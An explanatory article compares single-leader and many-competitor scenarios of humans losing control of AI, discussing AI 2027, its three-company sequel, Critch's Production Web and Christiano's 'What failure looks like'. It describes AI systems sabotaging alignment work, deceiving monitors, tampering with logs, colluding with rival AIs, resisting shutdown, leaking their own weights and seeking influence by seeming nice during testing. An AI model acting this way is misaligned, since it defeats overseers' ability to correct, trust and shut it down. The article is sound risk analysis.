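# Unipolar and multipolar assumptions in scenarios of losing control of AI

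## What unipolar and multipolar mean in stories of losing control of AI

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI call a situation *unipolar* if it has one dominant actor and *multipolar* if it has several actors of comparable strength. The words come up most often in stories in which people can no longer direct or switch off the AI systems they have built. In some of these stories, one company or state programme (a *project*) gets far ahead of the rest and one of its systems takes over. In others, many firms run competing AI systems, and humans gradually lose influence without any system seizing power.

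Unipolar and multipolar scenarios differ in whether humans would lose control of AI inside one leading developer, in a contest between several, or across an economy full of AI systems. The difference matters for what people should do now. Securing one laboratory's computers helps a good deal if the danger is in that laboratory, but does almost nothing if firms and ministries across the economy have handed their decisions to AI systems.

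### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, defines loss-of-control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems able to do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition leaves the number of systems open, but it requires that nobody controls them. A rival's theft of a model therefore doesn't qualify by itself, because the thief may be able to control the model.

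Other definitions are narrower about whose control is lost. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point when the developer can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The two definitions nearly coincide if there is only one developer, but they differ if there are ten, because the other nine companies and their systems might still resist a system that its own developer can't control.

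There is also some movement over how final the loss has to be. The 2025 edition of the safety report spoke of "no clear path to regaining control", and that wording survives in the 2026 edition's own glossary and in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The newer phrase splits the cases in two, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its whole scheme for emergency response on that split between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A response plan is of some use when recovery is merely ruinous. When recovery is impossible, only prevention helps. (Impossible need not mean extinction, as the same paper points out: people might live on, marginalised, with no way back.)

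Plenty of trouble falls short of all this. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine bug to fix, deleted the production environment and rebuilt it, and so caused a 13-hour outage, as Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) recount in *Signals in the Noise*. To keep such events apart from catastrophes, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, proposed three degrees, which later papers have taken up:

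- *Deviation*: the event causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control*: the damage is great and containment is difficult, though still possible at a price.
- *Strict loss of control*: the event is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example.

The degrees of loss of control depend on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Stix and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate a cost, and four of those end in human extinction. They set the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion, a threshold US authorities used in 2011 to mark a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

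The degrees of loss of control are more useful than the numbers. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that is severe but brief, which is how Uuk and colleagues summarise the bounded case. Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. This matters for polarity because the economy-wide stories end with humanity alive but permanently sidelined. Bollinger and colleagues partly address this by adding time as another dimension, which distinguishes losing control in one event from losing it gradually through drift and dependency.

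### Three places where it could happen

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must tend to use those capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. The number of competitors most directly affects opportunity, and the kind of opportunity is different in each of the three places.

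In some stories, people lose control of AI inside one leading developer. The big AI companies have internal systems that are more capable than any the public can use. When a company sets such a system to work on AI research, the system gains access to the code, the computing power and perhaps the training of its own successor. A system with the wrong goals could disable or deceive its overseers, and people outside the company would be the last to find out. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* is one example.

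In a multipolar story, several developers compete, none is far ahead, and each knows it. A developer can limit what an AI system may do, which channels it may act through, and whether it touches anything critical, such as a power grid or a bank. These limits take money or time, and Bengio and colleagues note that deployers may therefore come under pressure to invest less in them. The system that escapes control belongs to one company, but it had so much freedom because of the rivalry between developers.

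Humans can also lose control across an economy without any AI system escaping. Managers and officials hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are good and because competitors are doing it, until the decisions are too many and too opaque for anyone to supervise. Bengio and colleagues call this *passive* loss of control and distinguish it from the *active* kind, in which systems work against oversight. In a well-known form of the argument, called *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Bollinger and colleagues describe the same process at the scale of one office. As an agent proves useful, its operators check its output less carefully and end up giving it authority they never meant to give. They say this route requires no capability that AI systems don't already have, whereas an agent that escapes and gathers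 resources for itself would need more than current systems have fully demonstrated.

The same story can be multipolar in one part and unipolar in another. For example, a race might push a laboratory into cutting corners, and the takeover might then happen entirely within that laboratory's own data centre.

### Three things that polarity counts

The vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and thought that a decisive lead in AI could produce one. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized two more terms. A *decisive strategic advantage* is strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination (EA Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*), and a *multipolar scenario* is one where no single AI or agent takes over the world (Alignment Forum,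 *Multipolar Scenarios*).

"Singleton" and "multipolar scenario" both describe outcomes. Writers on AI now also use "unipolar" and "multipolar" for two facts about what comes before the outcome, which causes a lot of confusion.

People who call the AI race multipolar usually mean the *number of projects during development*: several companies or states are building frontier models, and none has a large lead. This does not determine how many actors hold power at the end. Suppose five companies stay within three months of one another for years, until one automates its own research, improves faster than the other four can follow, and gets a decisive strategic advantage. The outcome is then unipolar, although development was multipolar almost until the end. A single project could also leave power with many actors, if several governments pooled their work in one data centre that they all inspect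 and each kept a veto over what the finished system does.

*The number of distinct AI systems.* If one company trains one model and runs 200,000 copies of it at once, there is one project, but the copies can reasonably be counted as one system or as 200,000. They have the same trained parameters, so they share the same flaws and any goals that training produced. But each copy has its own task and its own running memory, and nothing guarantees that they coordinate, so a story has to specify whether they act together. Counting companies can overstate the number of distinct systems when many firms build their products on one underlying model. The danger in that case is *correlated failure*, in which systems that look independent go wrong in the same way at the same time because they share a cause.

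*The number of holders of power at the end.* Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It may contain huge numbers of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. It may even arise without conquest, if all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold the same values. Bostrom saw its appeal in coordination, since a singleton can stop an arms race that separate powers cannot. The great danger he saw was that, unlike a badly run state, which loses people and ground to its neighbours, a bad singleton would face no outside correction.

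None of the three counts determines whether humans are still in charge. If a dictator's AI systems obey him perfectly, the outcome is unipolar, but it isn't loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because the dictator has control. A scenario is multipolar as long as no single agent has taken over the world, so it could be one in which a thousand AI systems divide the world among themselves and leave humans with none of it.

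The term "decisive strategic advantage" also needs care, because the condition is hard to meet. It depends on the strength of the opposition, so capabilities that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 would fail today. The EA Forum entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI system could therefore do catastrophic and irreversible harm without ever being able to rule the world.

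### Leads, speeds and goals

A project's *lead* is how many months it is ahead of the next one, and that gap is the next project's *lag*. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In different stories it lasts anywhere from weeks to decades.

The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster a project makes algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing power) with its AI systems than it would without them. At a multiplier of 10, a project makes ten months of such progress in one month. A three-month lead then amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old speed, provided the pursuer has no similar boost. This is why people who expect a sharp takeoff worry about leads that would look trivial in other industries.

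*Misaligned* systems have goals that conflict with what their developers, users or society intend. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can happen because people specify a goal that poorly represents the one they meant, or because the system learns the wrong goal in training. In one example of the second problem, a game-playing agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues what its developers intend. They regard this as sufficient but not necessary for control, since strong enough safeguards might contain even a misaligned system. Alignment is always with someone in particular, so when there are several developers, a system can be aligned with one of them and dangerous to the others.

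An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Releasing one gives more people frontier technology and can narrow everyone else's gap with the leading developers, but it may reduce the number of distinct systems in use if everyone adopts the same model.

### What kind of evidence there is

Five kinds of evidence bear on where humans would lose control: formal models of races and takeovers; studies that vary the number of projects and compare the resulting scenarios; measurements of the gap between developers, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model; experiments on how AI systems behave, alone and with one another; and the incidents of 2025 and 2026. None of this evidence comes from an actual loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues, writing in June 2026, could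 not test their detection methods against real cases because none had been confirmed. They do cite a monitoring project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which reviewed more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Those incidents are warning signs, but they fall far short of a loss of control.

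The experiments have a similar limit. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. No study scored high on external validity, meaning whether laboratory findings would carry over to real deployment. That may never change for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher will let a system escape to test whether it can. The tested systems also date from mid-2025 or earlier, at least a generation behind the frontier.

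Another gap, which matters more for polarity than for the risk as a whole, is that the most careful reviews have examined AI systems that break out of control far more closely than economies that give up control to AI. All eight properties belong to individual systems. Uuk and colleagues excluded the passive route, the chapter on loss of control by Bengio and colleagues concentrates on the active one, and the work of Stix and colleagues is missing disempowerment cases. The evidence for the economy-wide story is thin partly because few people have looked for it.

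## Scenarios with one or two leading projects

The best-known scenario of people losing control of AI inside one leading developer is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., April 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors wanted a forecast concrete enough for others to check afterwards, so *AI 2027* describes events month by month and gives numbers for nearly everything. In one ending, AI kills everyone, and in the other, a committee of ten to twenty people ends up controlling the strongest AI systems on Earth.

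Both endings of AI 2027 depend on the assumption that one project has a lead. AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. China's leading project, DeepCent, is also fictional.

### The numbers behind OpenBrain's lead

OpenBrain aims to build AI systems that are good at AI research, so that each system helps build the next. Its progress multiplier rises as follows.

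| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | Where the rivals are |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Several public models match or beat OpenBrain's older model, Agent-0 |
| January 2027 | 3 | DeepCent, about six months behind in mid-2026, prepares to steal a model |
| March 2027 | 4 | DeepCent is learning to run the stolen Agent-2 efficiently |
| June 2027 | 10 | A month later, other US companies approach OpenBrain's level of January |
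| August 2027 | 25 | DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | DeepCent is still two months behind |

The paper attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to computing power, which grows at its usual speed. Making algorithmic progress 10 times faster therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

OpenBrain's lead comes from better software rather than more computing power. In August 2027 it has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%. All US companies together have 70%, so OpenBrain's American competitors have about 50%, two and a half times as much as OpenBrain. Their software is worse because they have weaker AI systems to write it.

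DeepCent narrows OpenBrain's lead with the Chinese government's help. In mid-2026 the government starts to pool the country's AI research in one collective, and in February 2027 its spies steal the trained parameters of Agent-2. This cuts DeepCent's lag from six months to two. China still loses ground, because in August a month of work gives DeepCent ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress and OpenBrain twenty-five.

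Automated research hardly lengthens OpenBrain's lead in months. The other American companies are still roughly half a year behind in July 2027, well inside the initial range in AI 2027. But because research is faster, each month of lead now represents more progress.

### From a lead to a loss of control

In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The company decides not to release it, officially out of caution but also because it wants the system for its own research. From then on the public sees only weaker models, such as the cheap Agent-3-mini that goes on sale in July.

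Very few people know what the best system can do. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the number at 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials, not counting spies. Only ten of the 200 employees work on alignment. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so it does not show the institute models that it uses only internally.

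By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human. Agent-4 is misaligned, and unlike earlier models it works against its makers on purpose. The evidence of this is ambiguous. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been putting effort into sabotage. Detectors trained to spot deceptive thinking repeatedly flag Agent-4, but they also give false alarms. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

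At this point, AI 2027 needs OpenBrain to have a large lead over its American competitors and a small one over its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain can keep its best model secret because no American company is close to releasing something similar, but it feels unable to stop because DeepCent is close enough to overtake it. If DeepCent were nine months behind, a two-month freeze would do OpenBrain little harm. If another American company were level with OpenBrain, keeping the model secret would be much less useful.

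Agent-4 never tries to break out of the data centre because it has no reason to. It already does most of the research and runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and its next job is to design its successor, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to itself instead of to the company. The usual defences against escape do little in this scenario, because Agent-4's managers keep giving it more work.

(One technical assumption matters a great deal here. The authors have OpenBrain adopt a way of reasoning that humans can't read. If the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, they write, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story more optimistic.)

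### Where the state and the armed forces enter

The US Defense Department first appears in late 2026, when it starts to hire OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. A few months later OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, which is a little worse than the best human hackers but can run as thousands of copies at once. The administration moves AI from fifth to second on its list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the President decides against it.

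After Agent-2 is stolen, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they fail because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain's contract soon requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk to the press.

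In August the White House prepares in case America's lead shrinks. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take the data centres of the trailing US companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world computing power from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted, though the government might buy them off. The Pentagon also drafts a plan to bomb Chinese data centres. A much smaller group works on what to do if an AI system goes rogue, which most officials think unlikely.

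Until October, almost everything the government does protects OpenBrain's lead. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Congress and the courts don't intervene because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. In October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* the safety team's memo about Agent-4. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee with the company's leaders, which has to decide whether to keep using the system.

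### The race ending and the slowdown ending

The endings split at this vote, which goes 6–4 in each of them.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 are at work, monitored by older models that are either obsolete or colluding with it. China, three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' findings on misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the Americans refuse because they are winning.

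In *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-5 gains authority without a coup, because people find it useful. It gives excellent advice and does ordinary lobbying extremely well. *AI 2027* dates the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future to December 2027, when the economy is booming and nothing looks wrong. Agent-5 then persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing.

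Only DeepCent's new system, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. Its goals are also misaligned, but in a different way. The two systems agree to support each other's interests against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its public purpose is to serve America and China, but its actual goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned systems. In mid-2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons.

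The trailing US companies drop out of this ending. Nobody seizes their data centres, and the scenario doesn't explain what they are doing with half the world's computing power while a Chinese project with a fifth as much remains a serious player. Perhaps they are too far behind to matter. But DeepCent matters because it stole a model and pooled its country's resources, and the American companies could at least have tried to pool theirs.

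In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess, though OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first. Engineers cut off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, and researchers question the copies separately. The copies can no longer coordinate, so their lies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Progress is much slower as a result, because Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

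To protect the lead, the President now carries out what was only planned in the race ending. He uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five main trailing US companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, giving it 50% of the world total. The companies' leaders accept this in return for a place in the merged project, and some of them join the Oversight Committee. The safer course therefore leaves OpenBrain with no American competitor.

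DeepCent catches up by December 2027, but OpenBrain has five times its computing power and pulls ahead again. Chinese officials are unwilling to slow down, so they accept an inadequate alignment method that seems good enough. In July 2028 DeepCent-2, without its government's knowledge, offers to betray China to Safer-4, OpenBrain's aligned superintelligence, in exchange for resources in space. The two systems agree that Safer-4 will get most of space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They also draft a decoy treaty for the public, and a Consensus-1 again enforces the real deal. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Two years later China's AI systems help a bloodless coup succeed, and countries join a world government that America clearly controls.

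In both endings, two AI systems strike a bargain that most humans know nothing about, and one new system enforces it. Humans survive in the slowdown ending because one of the bargaining systems is honest with the people it works for. The presence of a second AI system doesn't save anyone in either ending, though in the slowdown ending that system's weakness lets Safer-4 give up less in the bargain.

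Even in the better case, *AI 2027* leaves open whether the Oversight Committee hands its power back to elected institutions or keeps it for good. If the committee kept it, the outcome would be unipolar and very bad for democracy, but not a loss of control of AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't recommend the course taken in the better case, and they call its assumptions about alignment optimistic.

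### The objection to a single OpenBrain

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to representing the whole American AI industry as one leading company. It argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close in ability and differ in ways that matter. It calls treating the nearest competitor as three or more months behind "very wrong", because the race between close rivals is a large part of what will happen.

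The writer also argues that the companies are likely to stay close because the leader's progress helps those behind. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, people talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI once had a clear lead but lost it.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect gaps between companies to widen as the company with the best model uses it to build a better one, while its competitors work with weaker models. The disagreement is about whether this compounding advantage outweighs the spread of ideas through leaks and job changes once AI does much of the research. While multipliers are near 1, that spread can easily keep up. At a multiplier of 10, an idea that takes two months to leak to a competitor arrives after the leader has made twenty months of progress at the earlier pace.

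AI 2027's own plot suggests that secrets leak easily, though. In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain's staff still share houses with employees of other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Stopping this takes security clearances and, by August, wiretaps on OpenBrain's employees. The lead would be much harder to hold without the state's help in keeping secrets.

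In the same discussion, one of the scenario's authors conceded that their own tabletop exercises keep the companies separate, and that over the previous six months he had come to see the race as closer than he had realised. He still thought the assumption reasonable, since regression to the mean could bring back a lead of a couple of months within a few years. That lead would still be shorter than the scenario's range of three to nine months, and measurements are needed to tell whether real gaps are close to that range.

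### What fails if three companies are level

The organisation behind the scenario, AI Futures Project, has since explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which go into 2027 only one month behind it. DeepCent starts more than six months behind. AI Futures Project made the change because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

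Secrecy breaks down first, because each company needs customers and investors and so releases powerful agents sooner than OpenBrain did when it led alone. While updating a hospital network's software, NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die of overdoses. According to its logs, the model had identified the danger. After the public outcry, Congress orders companies to hand over their frontier models for national security tests. As a result, people outside the companies learn what AI systems can do, and what can go wrong with them, months before the memo about Agent-4 leaks.

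The leading system can also now be replaced. The White House has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, examine each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and is good at casting doubt on Elara-3's accusations, so the results look ambiguous to human experts. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway. He can do this because Elara-3 is still running, though he worries about losing ground to China.

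Agent-4 can't count on staying inside OpenBrain long enough to build its successor, because another American model is ready to replace it. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and joins forces with DeepCent's system. Later it leaks its own parameters to the public and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen countries accept. American officials in *AI 2027* had worried that an AI system would escape and ally with a foreign power, which happens in this scenario. People lose control across several countries and data centres instead of inside one company.

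Other steps still hold. Slowing down is still a disadvantage, and a greater one, because a company that pauses loses to domestic competitors as well as overseas ones. The three-way race does not last. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October 2027, and in November the President sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris under the Defense Production Act. Within ten months of a nearly level start, the United States again has one dominant project. A scenario can begin with close competitors and still end with a single leader if the government thinks it needs one.

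The scenario ends with a negotiated split of space in which DeepCent's system gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Humanity survives but loses three quarters of its possible future.

The extra companies alone do not explain this better result, because the scenario also changes other assumptions. Agent-4 now resists being shut down, alignment is somewhat easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion plays a larger role. The writer, who was more hopeful about alignment than the rest of the team, thinks that having more companies makes it more likely that at least one aligned system exists, but also that at least one misaligned system does, and he calls the net effect uncertain. He also gave little weight to the harm that racing does to safety work, because OpenBrain already spent only 3% of its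 computing power on alignment in the original. Kokotajlo found the upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the team's exercises.

Kokotajlo conceded a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to switch it off. He now thinks that it would probably find some way to fight. This weakens the ending even if OpenBrain is far ahead, because a scenario with one leading company can't assume that the system will stay contained once it expects to be shut down.

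### One company and no match for its system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a simpler story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company, Galvanic, trains a system called Sable, which hides its goals, copies itself beyond the company's control, and eventually destroys humanity, using an engineered disease along the way. No other system is strong enough to stop it. They present this as one example of how things could go, but their thesis covers any group, anywhere, that builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

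If two other companies were level with Galvanic, Sable could no longer count on acting unopposed. The plot would have to change, because another company's system might detect the escape or help people protect the computers and laboratories that Sable needs. The thesis would hardly be affected. If today's methods produce misaligned superintelligence whoever uses them, three level companies would produce three such systems. An additional misaligned system may be of little help to people, as with DeepCent-2 in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

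The book and the AI Futures Project's closer race disagree mainly about whether any company could succeed at alignment. Elaris does so in the scenario, so having several companies gives humanity an ally. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any company could succeed with present methods. They think the number of developers affects how long the world has and which company makes the fatal mistake, but not whether one makes it.

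### Later changes to the dates

*AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 was its most likely single year for superhuman AI at publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Critics often read the scenario as a prediction that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027. At publication, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the milestone that OpenBrain reaches in March 2027, was already 2030. In July 2025, *AI 2027* revised its forecasting model, which moved the model's median a year and a half later but kept 2027 as a serious possibility.

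The AI Futures Project thinks its scenario would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because events depend more on the speed of takeoff than on when it begins. That is fair for the mechanism, but the particular numbers are less secure. The gap of three to nine months and the 20% share of computing power were guesses about 2027, and a few extra years could bring the companies closer together or leave one of them far ahead.

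The AI Futures Project's advice has since moved away from consolidation. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow down research, require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, the President closes the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies to give OpenBrain room to be careful.

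## Scenarios with many competing firms and models

In *AI 2027*, people lose control of AI inside one company's data centre, and a committee of ten could have voted to prevent it. Other writers describe futures in which nobody holds such a vote. Many firms use AI systems, each firm does what its market rewards, and after some years people can no longer change the direction of their economy. This can happen without any firm having a lead over the others or any AI system planning a takeover.

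### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, then an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing software companies turn it into management assistants. The assistants read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff for them. The story continues as follows:

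1. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry automate management, sometimes including the chief executive.
2. The most automated companies make deals fastest. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another and with robotic manufacturers, until together they need nothing from companies outside the group. This group is the Production Web.
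3. One of its companies builds an engineering assistant, which can also improve the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace almost all the workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.
4. The companies stop waiting for human-run banks and pay one another in digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.
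6. People finally agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with some of the parts rearranged, and each version ends with human extinction. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, software organisations trade on their own account. They have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and in the second year three of them divide the Earth between their factories.

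The versions share a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. In the Production Web, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going. If a government shuts down one automated firm or makes it safer, another firm takes its customers.

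The retellings make the idea clear but don't test it, because Critch chose the details and put the same pressure into every version. He also assumes that inefficient firms soon lose, but real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes reject the cheaper option.

Critch writes that a single dominant agent could surely cover the planet with factories, but he thinks this is more likely with many actors, because competition favours whoever produces things fastest.

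### Would an aligned firm abandon its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed that competition would push firms to automate, trade and reinvest, but he could not see which decision in the story would hurt people. He argued that a fully automated firm that did what its shareholders wanted would also join the Production Web and produce as efficiently as possible, but the proceeds would still belong to the shareholders. In the discussion of the post, he asked Critch at what point such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. In his view, an aligned chief executive would explain the situation to directors who were worried, and if food ran short, it would work as hard to get food as it had worked to build factories.

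In Critch's scenario, company boards choose to give up control of their automated chief executives. At first, the system meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings make the firm slower than its competitors, so the directors tell the system to act without them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Each board wants the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. The firms become less aligned with their owners, and the owners consent to this.

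Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so a tiny shortfall can matter a lot if it compounds. Christiano replied that the system Critch described was simply misaligned. An AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

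So far their disagreement is partly about a word, but they also disagreed about the facts of how much it costs a firm to keep serving human ends. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99% of their income and another saves 95%, the second investor's share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case.) People would need only a small part of such an economy to live safely and well.

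Critch accepted that the long-run disadvantage is small, but thought that a small advantage could be decisive early on. In his example, part of one society comes to value efficient business over everything else, a shift too subtle for its leaders to react to. That society grows faster, and its competitor adopts the same habits to keep up. Automated firms in the two societies also agree easily on simple objectives, such as producing more, while the societies fail to agree on complicated ones, such as protecting human values.

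Christiano didn't see why competition would select for that kind of cooperation. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese firms for free would do worse than one that charged for them. Critch answered that two automated firms might strike any deal that benefited both. He added that the parts of a company that bargain fastest would gradually take over the rest, but the two didn't settle the point.

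Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would let competition lead to human extinction. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, and China had more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. He argued that a handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and would want to if their AI advisers honestly told them that they were about to die. He accepted that this might change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most.

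Christiano showed that competition alone doesn't take anything away from shareholders. Something must also go wrong when they delegate to AI systems. Critch gave a plausible reason why boards would knowingly accept a worse delegate, which matters because people usually assume that firms have every incentive to keep their own systems under control. Neither had a formal model or data on how quickly a careful firm loses to a careless one, and much of the disagreement depends on that. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the story is plausible only if people fail both to align systems and to coordinate, and Critch agreed.

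Christiano's objection also applies only to people who own shares in automated firms, and many people own few or none.

### *What failure looks like*

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is an earlier story about AI systems spreading through society, with a slow part and a sudden one. Christiano thought these were the most important problems to expect if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend.

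In the slow part, society gets the results it can measure, which are not always the ones it wants. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to check, but it can't teach the machine to help Bob work out whether he should. As AI systems become better at hitting measurable targets, institutions meet their targets in ways that defeat the targets' purpose. Police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable corporations, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect.

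At first, people notice the problems and choose better measures. Eventually society becomes so complicated that finding better measures also requires AI systems, which are trained on another measurable target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while.

The sudden part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own purposes will also score well, because good scores bring it influence. Testing for systems that seem nice then rewards influence-seekers that are good at seeming nice. These systems behave well while they depend on human institutions. Eventually, so much is automated that people couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack,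 a few systems go wrong, others follow, and the influence-seekers no longer have a reason to cooperate. In a quiet version, military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

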